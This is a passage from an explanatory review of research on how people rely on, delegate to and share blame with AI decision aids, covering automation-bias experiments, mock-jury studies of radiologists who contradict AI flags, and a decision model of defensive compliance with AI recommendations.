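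Working with a partner can also increase effort. Cymek cites an experiment by Domeinski and colleagues as evidence of social compensation, in which people work harder to make up for a weak partner. Something similar may happen with AI. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), people working with an AI teammate made more control actions than people in all-human teams, although the AI acted about as often as a human teammate did. The researchers think people were compensating for what they saw as the AI's shortcomings. The extra actions upset the team's coordination and contributed to worse results. A radiologist who thinks poorly of a tool might likewise double-check scans that it had read correctly.

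Other studies tested whether a second person protects a crew against automation bias. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a flight simulation with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. An automated aid announced events that needed a response, but failed to announce six of them and gave six wrong instructions. The gauges and map were always right, and the participants knew it. Crews made an average of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, out of a possible six of each, and a second person made no significant difference to either figure.

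Two independent observers should have done much better. If each missed 31% of the unannounced events, as these figures imply, both would miss the same event less than 10% of the time, or about 0.6 of the six. But the crew members were not independent, and the co-pilot was less free to watch because of the 75 multiplication problems they also had to work through. Only the pilot could press the buttons. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same lack of a team advantage in the published version of the study. The researchers did not record how much each person monitored, so the result shows that a second person is a poor safeguard against automation bias, but not that loafing is the reason.

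### Feeling responsible and checking carefully

If unclear responsibility causes over-reliance by making people feel less responsible, people who feel less responsible should check less. Another experiment in Skitka's report provides some support for this. Students with the automated aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of them. Among 39 students with the aid, those who agreed more strongly that it had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" made more omission errors (correlation 0.44) and more commission errors (correlation 0.66).

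These correlations are fairly strong, but the students answered the questions after the flights. Someone who had left the monitoring to the aid, for whatever reason, would probably agree with that statement. The errors also correlated about as strongly with the belief that the aid made responses more accurate, so trust in the aid could explain them equally well.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers found a similar pattern among pilots of airline-type aircraft with computerised displays, known as "glass cockpits". Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. But the researchers' attempts to make pilots more accountable had no significant effect on performance. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, without one causing the other.

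In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) changed how responsible people felt. They had 274 participants oversee an autonomous delivery drone in ten short videos. In each video, the drone got into difficulty and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. An AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the participant's group. In the final video, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated their agreement with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone".

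Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than everyone else. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and understood it less. Those with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six, so feeling responsible depended on having a real choice, not on the number of options. This was true even though nobody could have prevented the final crash.

A reduced sense of agency explains this better than diffusion of responsibility does, because the people with only one available action had no real decision to make. It is less clear whether they passed any responsibility to the AI. According to the paper's abstract, judgements of the AI's responsibility did not change between groups, but the detailed results show a significant difference between people with one action and people with six. Judgements of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly.

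The experiment does not show that feeling less responsible makes people careless. In the first nine videos, the single-action group made the best decisions because the AI always left the correct action available. The group rejected the offered action in only 22 of 700 decisions, but rejecting it could not have saved the drone. To find out whether the group had stopped checking, the researchers would have needed the AI to offer a wrong action when a better one existed.

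Other results also weaken the link between agency and action. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes a study of self-driving cars in which people generally accepted responsibility for the vehicle, but their sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to take back control if something went wrong. People who trusted the car more were less aware of the situation. Working with a machine doesn't always make people feel less responsible, either. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found that people imagining a shared mistake took more responsibility with an AI partner than with a human one.

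The way a person and an AI work together may also affect effort. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026), a study of group discussions with a generative AI agent, one of the two human participants reported less loafing when the interface used a "Roundtable" layout than when it kept the agent at the periphery or in a separate breakout. The other participant, whose preferences in the task were more flexible, reported no difference. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people who worked interactively with an AI did better than people alone, even on problems the AI could not solve by itself. In a second dataset, where the AI only gave one-way advice, the advice did not improve people's answers on the cases the AI got wrong. Conversation may keep people thinking more than a finished answer does, but the two datasets came from different settings, and better answers are not a direct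 measure of effort.

### Vague instructions and cheating

Almost all of these experiments told people quite clearly what their job was, even when they shared it. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) provides rare evidence that vagueness itself affects behaviour. Its 597 participants each saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one to six cents per roll, depending on the number they reported, so they could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they had seen.

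Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had to delegate the reports to a simple computer program, and the researchers varied how precisely they had to instruct it. One group specified which number to report for each possible roll. Another chose one of three sets of example reports for the program to learn from. The first set was honest, the second was partly dishonest, and the third always reported a six. The last group set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

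About 95% of those who reported for themselves were honest. The figure fell to about 75% with explicit rules, 50% with example reports and 15% with the dial. In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and those who did behaved in much the same way. Köbis and colleagues argue that the vaguer methods let people obtain a dishonest report without spelling out the lie. People who wrote explicit rules had to spell out any lie, so the unexpected drop from 95% to 75% suggests that delegation alone can make some people less honest.

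The size of the drop is harder to interpret. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have appeared honest about 14% of the time, close to the observed figure. The main findings also held when the researchers compared the numbers people reported, but careless use of the dial would have inflated those numbers too. Random choice explains the results for the example reports less well, because it would have made only a third of people appear honest, and half did.

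The reason for the cheating is also uncertain. The researchers asked participants about their moral emotions, but the answers showed no clear pattern, so it is only an inference that vague instructions made people feel less responsible for the lie. The participants were instructing a program, not checking its work. The closest equivalent for a radiologist would be telling a tool to "prioritise speed" and not asking how it did so.

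Vague language does not always lead people to request more cheating. When another 390 people wrote instructions in their own words, only about a quarter asked for cheating, roughly the same as with explicit rules. They did not ask for significantly more cheating from a language model than from a human agent. In a similar experiment on tax reporting, however, people intended AI agents to declare slightly less of their income than human agents (82.9% compared with 85.0%). People may be more tempted to cheat when an interface offers dishonesty as a ready-made setting than when they have to write the request themselves.

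Other experiments on delegation found no harm, or even a benefit. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, some participants could secretly hand their decisions to a language model, and on average did so about 41% of the time. The people dealing with them could not tell whether a person or the model had decided, yet payoffs were no lower than when everyone knew they were dealing with a person. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that, in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss, people cooperated more when they delegated.

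## Who gets blamed when a person and an AI err together

People who choose defensively have to guess how managers, jurors and others will divide the blame after a mistake. Psychologists and legal scholars have studied these judgments mainly with vignettes, short written stories in which one or two details vary between readers.

### Sharing a mistake with an AI

Nyilasy and colleagues found that participants took more responsibility for a shared mistake when their partner was an AI. They also tested how people judge someone else in that position. Across four experiments, 1,801 people read about a team that processed bank loans, made up of either two employees or an employee and an AI system. An investigation found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay, but participants never learned which member had caused it.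 They divided the responsibility on a slider from 0 to 100, where a higher score assigned more of it to one particular employee. In some versions, that employee was the participant.

In every comparison, participants held the employee more responsible when the partner was an AI than when it was a human, by between 7 and 14 points and usually by about 10. In the fourth experiment, they gave an employee called Jo a responsibility score of 64 with an AI partner and 55 with a human one. People who imagined themselves in Jo's place gave themselves lower scores, 56 and 45, but the AI partner raised their scores by a similar amount. The seriousness of the mistake did not significantly affect the increase, which was about as large for filing errors as for falsified financial records.

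Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the result to perceived autonomy. An AI seems less free than a colleague to act differently, because it works within instructions and limits set by people, so people assign more responsibility to the partner who could have questioned or overruled it. In the second experiment, participants saw the employee as having more autonomy relative to an AI than relative to a colleague, and this difference statistically accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points of extra responsibility. Neither how much of a mind people saw in the AI nor any threat to their self-worth explained the effect.

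That leaves more than half of the effect unexplained. Participants also rated autonomy just after assigning responsibility, so some may have been justifying their earlier answer. A stronger test would vary how much freedom the AI has and measure whether the blame changes.

The effect may also depend on nobody knowing who made the mistake. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham gave 628 people stories about driving, medicine and military decisions in which it was clear whether each party had broken a norm. People put more blame on the party that had broken one, regardless of whether it was a human or a machine. Blaming one party also reduced the blame for the other. If the bank's auditors had traced the bad loans to the AI, the employee might have been blamed less.

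The extra responsibility does not always appear when people make an actual choice, either. *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018) used a modified dictator game, a standard economics experiment about dividing money with someone who has no say. People who made the decision jointly with a machine felt no more or less responsible or guilty than people who made it with another person. The game differs from the loan stories in many ways, including that no auditor reports a mistake.

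### How much the person contributed

Whether it is fair to blame the person depends partly on how much they contributed to the outcome. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) proposed a way to measure this contribution, which they call causal responsibility. A person can have very little causal responsibility even when they have full legal liability.

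For an aid that gives a yes-or-no output, such as a tool that either flags a scan or doesn't, the measure depends on how well someone could predict the person's action from the aid's output alone:

Responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X)

Here X is the person's final action and Y is the aid's output. H(X) is the entropy of the action, a standard measure of uncertainty in bits, which equals −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) over the possible actions. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about the action that remains once the output is known. The ratio is the share of uncertainty about the action that the output does not account for. It is 0 if the output determines the action and 1 if the two are unrelated.

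Suppose that a tool flags 50 of 100 test scans and the radiologist reports a bleed in 50. The chance that the radiologist reports a bleed on any one scan is then 50%, so H(X) is 1 bit. If the radiologist agrees with the tool on 45 of the flagged scans and 45 of the unflagged ones, the uncertainty that remains after seeing the tool's output is −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1), or about 0.47 bits. The radiologist's causal responsibility is then 47%. It drops to about 8% if they agree on 99% of the scans, and to zero if they always agree.

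The measure doesn't account for why the two agree. If the radiologist and the tool both read every scan correctly, they will always agree, and the radiologist will score zero even after examining each scan thoroughly and ignoring the tool. Someone who clicked "accept" a hundred times would get the same score. A low score means the person's reports added little to what the tool's output already indicated. The score is also an average over many decisions, so it cannot show who caused a particular missed bleed.

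Douer and Meyer then compared this measure with what people believe about responsibility. For *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (2022), they recruited 30 pairs of engineering students for a simulated factory inspection. One student, the actor, used the height of a rectangle and an automated alert to judge whether each item was intact or defective. The other sat behind and watched. Each pair inspected 100 items with each of two alerts. The better alert caught 87% of defects and wrongly flagged 13% of intact items. The weaker one caught 69% and wrongly flagged 31%, about as accurate as the actor working alone.

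An actor who used the alerts as well as possible would have had a causal responsibility of 12% with the better alert and 69% with the weaker one. The students had 49% and 81%, so they relied on the better alert far too little. People behaved almost identically in earlier experiments without observers, reported in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), so a silent observer seems to have made no difference.

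Afterwards, both students rated the actor's contribution on a seven-point scale. Actors gave themselves 4.5 with the weaker alert and 2.5 with the better one, while observers gave them 4.2 and 3.1. Observers noticed that the better alert left less for the actor to do, but they lowered their rating only about half as much as actors did. Across both alerts, the two roles gave similar ratings on average. But the observers' error would count against someone who rightly follows a very good system, because observers would hold that person too responsible for its occasional failures.

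The observers rated contribution, not blame, and they had watched every decision. Douer and Meyer suspect that a more distant observer would make larger errors. They report that managers in a related control-room study, *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), held operators more responsible for bad outcomes than was justified.

### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In the same way, the person absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it, and so shields the system and its makers. The "liability sink" that Porter and colleagues describe is the legal version of the same idea.

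*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* provides some evidence that this happens. Participants read about a crash and rated, on separate 100-point scales, how responsible the driver, the automated car and its manufacturer were. They also rated the driver's likely awareness of the situation and ability to take control in time. They blamed the driver most, even though they recognised that the automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash. Victor and colleagues observed this reduced ability on a test track, where people hit an obstacle while looking straight at the road.

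But the driver in such cases does not take all the blame. In the last three lending experiments, participants used a slider to divide responsibility between the employee and the other team member, and they assigned the AI roughly 35% to 44% of it. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, people held AI systems and robots responsible and thought the machines deserved punishment. They also held everyone associated with the machine responsible to a similar degree.

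Observers took some account of control. They blamed a supervisor less if the machine was fully autonomous than if it worked under supervision, and they blamed the other people and organisations associated with it more. This suggests that they were not simply blaming the nearest human. A hospital that gave an AI agent more freedom might therefore reduce how much the public blames the supervising doctor, whether or not the doctor's legal position changed.

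It is also unclear whether people generally blame machines less than humans for the same failure. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* cites two studies on this. In one, people held an autonomous vehicle less responsible than a human driver for an equally severe accident. In the other, people judged a crash more harshly if automation had caused it.

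### Mock juries and the missed brain bleed

In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested a case very similar to that of the radiologist and the missed bleed. 652 people read about a radiologist being sued for missing a brain bleed, and another 682 read about one being sued for missing a cancer. Acting as jurors, they decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. A "no" meant siding with the patient or family who had sued.

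Each person read one of five versions. In the first, there was no AI. In two others, an AI tool had either missed the abnormality too or correctly flagged it. The last two repeated these but added an error rate. When the AI had missed the abnormality, jurors learned that its false omission rate was 1%, meaning that 1% of the scans it passed as clear were in fact abnormal. When it had flagged the abnormality, they learned that its false discovery rate was 50%, meaning that half of its flags were false alarms. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the results for both cases:

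| What jurors read | Sided against the radiologist, brain bleed | Sided against the radiologist, cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, 1% false omission rate disclosed | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, 50% false discovery rate disclosed | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but contradicting a correct AI raised blame by about 17 percentage points in the brain-bleed case and 13 in the cancer case. The radiologist got no clear protection when the AI missed the abnormality too. Blame fell from 56.3% to 50% in the brain-bleed case, which could easily be chance, and hardly fell in the cancer case.

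Disclosing the AI's error rates helped the radiologist considerably in the brain-bleed case. Jurors who were told that the false discovery rate was 50% were no longer significantly harsher than jurors in the version without AI. The benefit was smaller in the cancer case, at 6 or 7 points. With only about 136 people per version, differences of that size could be due to chance.

Bernstein's explanation is that people often think AI "is magic and gets everything perfect", and become more sympathetic to the radiologist when they learn that it makes errors (quoted in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*). In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein again suggests that hype around AI leads people to expect too much of it.

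But jurors may simply have been using the error rates they were given. If half of a tool's flags are false alarms, overruling one looks like an ordinary decision. If a tool is right about 99% of the scans it clears, a bleed it missed was probably hard to see, so agreeing with the tool looks sensible. Both rates favoured the radiologist. The researchers did not test a rate that made the radiologist look worse, such as flags that are right 95% of the time, so their results don't show that disclosing error rates always helps the defence.

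A second experiment from the group, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, kept the AI's correct flag but varied how the radiologist read the scan. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 mock jurors read about a patient with stroke symptoms. The radiologist saw no bleeding on the scan, and the patient then received a blood thinner and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag. In the other, they read it first without the AI and then again with the flag in view. Among jurors given the single-reading version, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% of those given the double-reading version.

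The first figure is close to the 72.9% in the earlier study, so the penalty for contradicting the AI appeared again. The second is close to the 56.3% for a radiologist who had no AI. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, the study did not explore the reasons. Jurors may have been impressed that the radiologist formed an independent opinion, or only that the radiologist looked twice. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because the same version included both. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a second reading would also help if the AI had missed the bleed.

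The double reading may not have deserved this leniency. The radiologist missed the bleed twice, the second time with a correct warning on the screen. In the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, doctors who judged first were no more accurate than doctors who saw the AI's answer first. A procedure can apparently make a doctor look more careful to jurors without making the patient safer.

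### Accepting or rejecting advice on treatment

In the radiology cases, the AI reported whether an abnormality was present. An AI that recommends treatment may advise doctors to depart from standard care. Legal scholars had warned that following such advice would expose doctors to lawsuits, because malpractice law favours standard care.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this on a representative sample of about 2,000 US adults. In the scenario, a hospital's AI system recommended a dose of a chemotherapy drug for a woman with ovarian cancer. The dose was either the standard 900 mg every three weeks or a nonstandard 4,500 mg. The doctor either accepted the recommendation or chose the other dose, and the treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same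 decision.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 US adults and added 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included the physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom the court appoints, where American courts leave the decision to lay jurors. The average ratings from the three groups of laypeople were as follows:

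| Doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted standard advice | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 |
| Rejected standard advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 |
| Accepted nonstandard advice | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 |
| Rejected nonstandard advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 |

All three groups thought it more reasonable to accept standard advice than to reject it. The German physicians agreed (p = 0.02).

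In the 2020 figures, giving the dose that the AI recommended raised a doctor's rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose it was. Giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68 points, whatever the AI had recommended. A doctor who accepted standard advice got both benefits and one who rejected it got neither, a gap of 1.90 points. A doctor who received nonstandard advice could get only one of the two, so losing the benefit of the standard dose offset most of the benefit of following the AI.

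It did not cancel out completely, because accepting nonstandard advice still scored 0.54 points higher than rejecting it, a statistically significant difference. Tobia and colleagues treated the two choices as equivalent because they had decided beforehand to disregard any difference smaller than half a standard deviation. In the newer data, the choice made no significant difference in any of the three groups, and all three passed the same test of equivalence. These results support neither the warning that following unusual AI advice would be legally dangerous nor the idea that doctors can protect themselves legally by sticking to standard care.

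The AI's backing also seems to have less effect than it once did. Among US adults in 2023, it raised ratings by 0.42 points, about a third of the increase three years earlier, and giving the standard dose raised them by 0.29. The two surveys worded the question somewhat differently, so attitudes may not really have changed. The German physicians were more lenient than either group of laypeople, and they rated accepting nonstandard advice as highly as accepting standard advice.

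Tobia and colleagues conclude that doctors can reduce their risk of liability by accepting standard advice. However, neither dosage study included a doctor without an AI, so the gap could equally come from a penalty for rejecting the advice. The radiology results suggest a penalty, since a radiologist who agreed with the AI fared about as well as one who had none, while a radiologist who contradicted it fared worse.

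Hindsight probably contributes to the harsher judgement of doctors who overrule an AI. The patient was harmed in every story, so doctors who rejected the AI's advice had turned down advice that appeared to be right, while those who accepted it had shared the AI's mistake. The stories never include a doctor who overrules a wrong AI and saves the patient, because nobody sues. Doctors who expect an AI to be wrong therefore have to weigh the chance of preventing harm by overruling it against the harsher judgement they would face if harm followed anyway.

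### How far vignettes predict verdicts

Participants in these experiments read a short account of a case and answer alone, whereas real jurors sit through days of evidence, hear experts from each side and decide together. Expert testimony could weaken the effect of an AI's flag by explaining how often such tools raise false alarms, or could strengthen it if jurors defer to an expert who favours the AI. The mock jurors also judged only the radiologist. They could not assign part of the blame to the hospital or the tool's developer, so their answers do not show how a jury would divide damages among several defendants.

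Many malpractice cases never reach a jury. Tobia and colleagues argue that jurors' opinions still matter, because both sides negotiate a settlement with the likely verdict in mind. Tacconelli and colleagues add that expected liability may affect doctors indirectly, through hospital policies, professional guidance and insurers.

The differences between versions are more trustworthy than the percentages themselves, which don't show that radiologists who contradict a correct AI will lose three-quarters of their cases. The effect went in the same direction in two countries, among laypeople and physicians, and for both diagnosis and treatment, so it probably reflects attitudes that real jurors bring to court. We don't know how large it would be after a full trial, and there have been too few real negligence cases involving medical AI to check.

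Defensive behaviour, though, depends less on the actual verdict than on the verdict a doctor expects. A radiologist who has read that jurors punish doctors who contradict an AI may act on that belief even if a real jury would be more forgiving. None of these experiments measured what blame doctors expected to receive or tested whether that expectation changed their decisions.

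## Following or overruling the AI to avoid blame

A doctor who expects harsher judgement for contradicting an AI has a reason to agree with it, even if they read the scan differently. People in many jobs had similar incentives long before AI. Artinger and colleagues note that some managers hire consultants after deciding what to do, so they have someone to blame if the plan fails. An AI recommendation that is already on the screen could serve the same purpose.

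### Defensive decisions before AI

In Artinger and colleagues' survey of public managers, 80% reported at least one defensive decision, and 17% said that at least half of their most important decisions were defensive. Their examples mostly involved awkward relationships at work, and few managers were worried about the law. In 35% of the examples, the manager wanted to avoid a conflict, and in 19% the manager gave in to pressure from superiors. One manager kept a senior colleague on the team despite being fairly sure that this would harm the service, and parts of the service then stalled for 16 months.

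Managers reported fewer defensive decisions when their teams treated failures as something to learn from instead of looking for a culprit (correlation −0.31). But managers who often decide defensively may also see their teams more negatively, so the correlation doesn't establish which causes which. In a later scenario experiment with 315 managers, Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025), in *Coping with uncertainty*, found that defensive decisions were more common when speaking up in a team felt unsafe and the team's leader also seemed inauthentic. The earlier survey asked about decisions managers had made themselves, so they presumably knew who would have to answer for them, and people can apparently decide defensively even when it is clear whose decision it is.

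The defensive option can be a risky one. Artinger and colleagues give the example of fund managers before the 2008 financial crisis who bought investments they thought overvalued because everyone else was buying them. Doctors, though, usually protect themselves by doing more. The same paper cites a survey in which 93% of US doctors reported practising defensive medicine, for instance by ordering unnecessary scans, and an estimate that defensive decisions account for 30% of US health spending.

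Frakes and Gruber (2019) measured how liability affects treatment without relying on doctors' reports. In the US Military Health System, active-duty patients treated at a military hospital cannot sue for malpractice. Their dependants can sue, and so can any patient treated at a civilian hospital. Frakes and Gruber compared active-duty patients in the two kinds of hospital, and used the other patients to account for general differences between the hospitals. They also studied closures of military hospitals, which moved active-duty patients to places where they could sue.

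NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) reports that when inpatients could not sue, spending on them was about 5% lower and they had 22% less diagnostic testing. There was no evidence that they fared worse on measures such as deaths and readmissions. The results come from the records of nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013.

A 5% difference is much smaller than surveys of doctors would suggest, and Frakes and Gruber describe their evidence as only "suggestive". Military doctors are more likely to be on a salary and active-duty patients are healthier than most, so the figure could be different elsewhere. Spending records also don't show why doctors ordered scans. Some may have defensively ordered scans they knew to be pointless. Others, after years under the threat of lawsuits, may have come to believe that careful doctors order such scans. In either case,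 the rule on who could sue was clear, so the doctors were responding to liability itself and not to uncertainty about who was liable.

### A penalty for being wrong against the AI

A general fear of lawsuits makes doctors order more tests whether or not they use an AI. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, modelled what a recommendation adds to that fear. In their model, a person chooses between a safe action and a risky one. For a radiologist, the safe action is to order another scan and the risky one is to sign the patient off as normal. The two possible mistakes are a needless scan, which carries a loss of c_I, and a missed bleed, which carries a loss of c_II.

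Let p be the probability of a bleed, as the radiologist judges it after taking everything into account, including the AI's output. Signing off has an expected cost of p × c_II, and ordering another scan has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_I. The scan is the better choice when

p > c_I / (c_I + c_II)

These are costs to the patient and the hospital, and the model assumes that the radiologist cares about them fully. McLaughlin and Spiess then add a personal cost for going against the recommendation and turning out to be wrong. It is Δ_II if the radiologist signs off a flagged scan that contains a bleed, and Δ_I if they order a needless scan after an all-clear. The radiologist therefore weighs these costs:

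| AI's output and radiologist's decision | Cost if there is no bleed | Cost if there is a bleed |
|---|---|---|
| Flag, orders another scan | c_I | 0 |
| Flag, signs off | 0 | c_II + Δ_II |
| All-clear, orders another scan | c_I + Δ_I | 0 |
| All-clear, signs off | 0 | c_II |

A mistake made in agreement with the AI costs nothing extra, and neither does overruling the AI and being right. The point at which the radiologist orders another scan now depends on what the AI recommended:

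After a flag: p > c_I / (c_I + c_II + Δ_II)

After an all-clear: p > (c_I + Δ_I) / (c_I + c_II + Δ_I)

In the paper, a flag would be a "safe" recommendation, because it recommends the cautious action, and an all-clear would be a "risky" one.

Suppose a missed bleed is nine times as bad as a needless scan, so c_I = 1 and c_II = 9. Without any penalty, the radiologist should order another scan when the probability of a bleed is above 1/10, or 10%. Now let Δ_II = 10, which makes missing a bleed that the AI flagged about twice as bad for the radiologist as an ordinary miss, and let Δ_I = 1. The threshold drops to 1/20, or 5%, after a flag and rises to 2/11, or about 18%, after an all-clear.

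A radiologist who sees a flag and puts the risk at 7% should sign off, because the expected loss is 0.07 × 9 = 0.63, compared with 0.93 for ordering another scan. The penalty raises the radiologist's expected loss from signing off to 0.07 × 19 = 1.33, which leads to defensive compliance: they order a scan that they don't think is worthwhile.

After an all-clear from the AI, the penalty has the opposite effect. A radiologist who puts the risk of a bleed at 15% should order another scan, because the expected loss is 0.85, compared with 1.35 for signing off. With the penalty, the radiologist's own expected loss from scanning doubles to 1.70, so they sign off instead, even though about one in seven of these patients has a bleed.

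Both radiologists read the scan correctly and had already used the AI's output to arrive at 7% and 15%. The penalty made them count that output a second time.

The penalty has no effect on people who are sure of their judgement. A radiologist who puts the risk at 2% will sign off despite a flag, and one who puts it at 60% will order a scan despite an all-clear. As the penalties grow, people follow the AI against their own judgement in more cases, until they overrule it only when they are practically certain. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that larger penalties never improve outcomes in their basic model and usually worsen them. Giving a recommendation can even be worse than giving none, for example if the penalties are very large and the AI has much less useful information than the doctor.

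They expect Δ_II to be larger than Δ_I in practice. An insurer may object to a needless test, but a patient is unlikely to sue over it. If Δ_I were zero, the threshold after an all-clear would stay at 10%, and blame would lead only to extra scans. The mock jurors were harsher on radiologists who had contradicted a correct flag, which is consistent with a penalty after a flag. Those experiments did not include a radiologist who ordered a needless scan after an all-clear, so they provide no evidence about Δ_I.

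### Other reasons for the same behaviour

McLaughlin and Spiess offer two explanations for the penalty. One is fear of lawsuits, audits or criticism. The other is prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of risky choices, which holds that people judge outcomes relative to a reference point and give losses more weight than equal gains. If the AI's recommendation sets the reference point and losses count λ times as much as gains, then Δ_I = (λ − 1) × c_I and Δ_II = (λ − 1) × c_II.

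With λ = 2, the radiologist's penalties would be 1 and 9, almost the same as in the example. A radiologist who never had to explain a decision to anyone, but hated the thought of having been wrong when the AI was right, would behave much like one who feared a lawsuit. Researchers who see people following an AI too often therefore can't conclude from this alone that those people are afraid of blame.

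People may also follow an AI because overruling it is a nuisance. McLaughlin and Spiess consider a version of the model with a fixed penalty for every override, right or wrong, such as the time it takes to write a justification. A fixed penalty of 0.5 would move the radiologist's thresholds to 5% and 15%, close to those in the example. The two versions differ when the radiologist is certain that a flag is wrong. If only mistakes carry a penalty, the radiologist overrules the flag. If every override carries a penalty greater than the loss from a needless scan, the radiologist orders the scan anyway. Researchers could use obvious AI errors to help tell the two motives apart.

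The model also assumes that people judge probabilities correctly, which makes any extra pull towards the AI harmful. Real people may overrule an AI when they shouldn't. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overruled it, and that most of the judges' overrides were no better than random. If the radiologist's 7% estimate should have been 12%, the penalty would have led to the right decision. McLaughlin and Spiess accept a related exception, when the person and the AI's designer disagree about how bad each mistake is. If a doctor worries too little about missed bleeds, pressure to follow a well-designed tool may help patients.

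### Withholding the recommendation

If recommendations distort decisions, a tool's designer can have it make fewer of them. McLaughlin and Spiess show that when a tool can only flag a scan or not, and doctors are reluctant to overrule a flag, the tool should under certain conditions flag fewer scans than it otherwise would. This makes its advice slightly less informative, but fear affects fewer decisions.

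A better option is to add a third output, "don't know", for cases where the AI has little basis for choosing an action. If the tool had shown "don't know" to the two radiologists in the example, and they had still put the risk at 7% and 15%, both would have made the right decision, because they would have had no recommendation to contradict. The doctor would also learn that the AI rated the case as borderline, which a flag or an all-clear can't show.

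With three outputs, a designer can always get results at least as good as those of the doctor alone or the AI alone, whichever is better. If the tool always shows "don't know", the doctor decides as they would without it. If it always recommends what the AI would do by itself, the doctor overrules it only when that seems worthwhile despite the penalty, so the results are no worse than the AI's own. A good design will usually do better than either of these designs.

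Many tools show a probability, and doctors may treat a high one as a recommendation to test. Hiding the probability loses information, but McLaughlin and Spiess find that hiding some probabilities can still help. In one of their examples, the doctor and the AI have separate evidence of equal weight, and a needless test is as bad as a missed diagnosis, so the doctor should test whenever their combined evidence puts the probability of disease above 50%.

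Suppose the doctor treats any AI score above 50% as a flag, and the penalty for wrongly overruling a flag is twice the loss from a mistake. The doctor's threshold for ordering a test then falls to 25% for flagged cases. In this example, the doctor's own evidence can never bring the probability that low after a score above 50%, so they order a test every time and their evidence has no effect on the decision. If the designer hides scores between 40% and 60%, which covers 40% of cases, the doctor has to decide those cases on their own evidence and makes some mistakes that the score would have prevented. But the extra loss from the doctor's mistakes, compared with perfect use of both sets of evidence, falls by about two-thirds.

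This depends on doctors treating a hidden score as neutral. If they took it as a sign of high risk, they might be as afraid to ignore it as to ignore a flag. If doctors weren't afraid to ignore flags, hiding scores would only deprive them of useful information. After a missed bleed, a hospital would also need to be ready to explain why it had hidden the AI's score from the radiologist. The result is mathematical, and McLaughlin and Spiess did not test it on people.

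### Bail judges in Kentucky

Testing whether a recommendation affects people beyond the information it carries requires one that gives them no new information. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found such a case in Kentucky. After an arrest, a court officer scored the person on a checklist of 12 questions about things such as previous convictions and missed court dates. The officer then phoned a judge and could mention whether the person's risk of missing court or being rearrested was low, moderate or high. The judge had a few minutes to decide whether the person must pay money to be released.

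In June 2011, a new state law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, but made no recommendation for people at high risk. Judges could overrule the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

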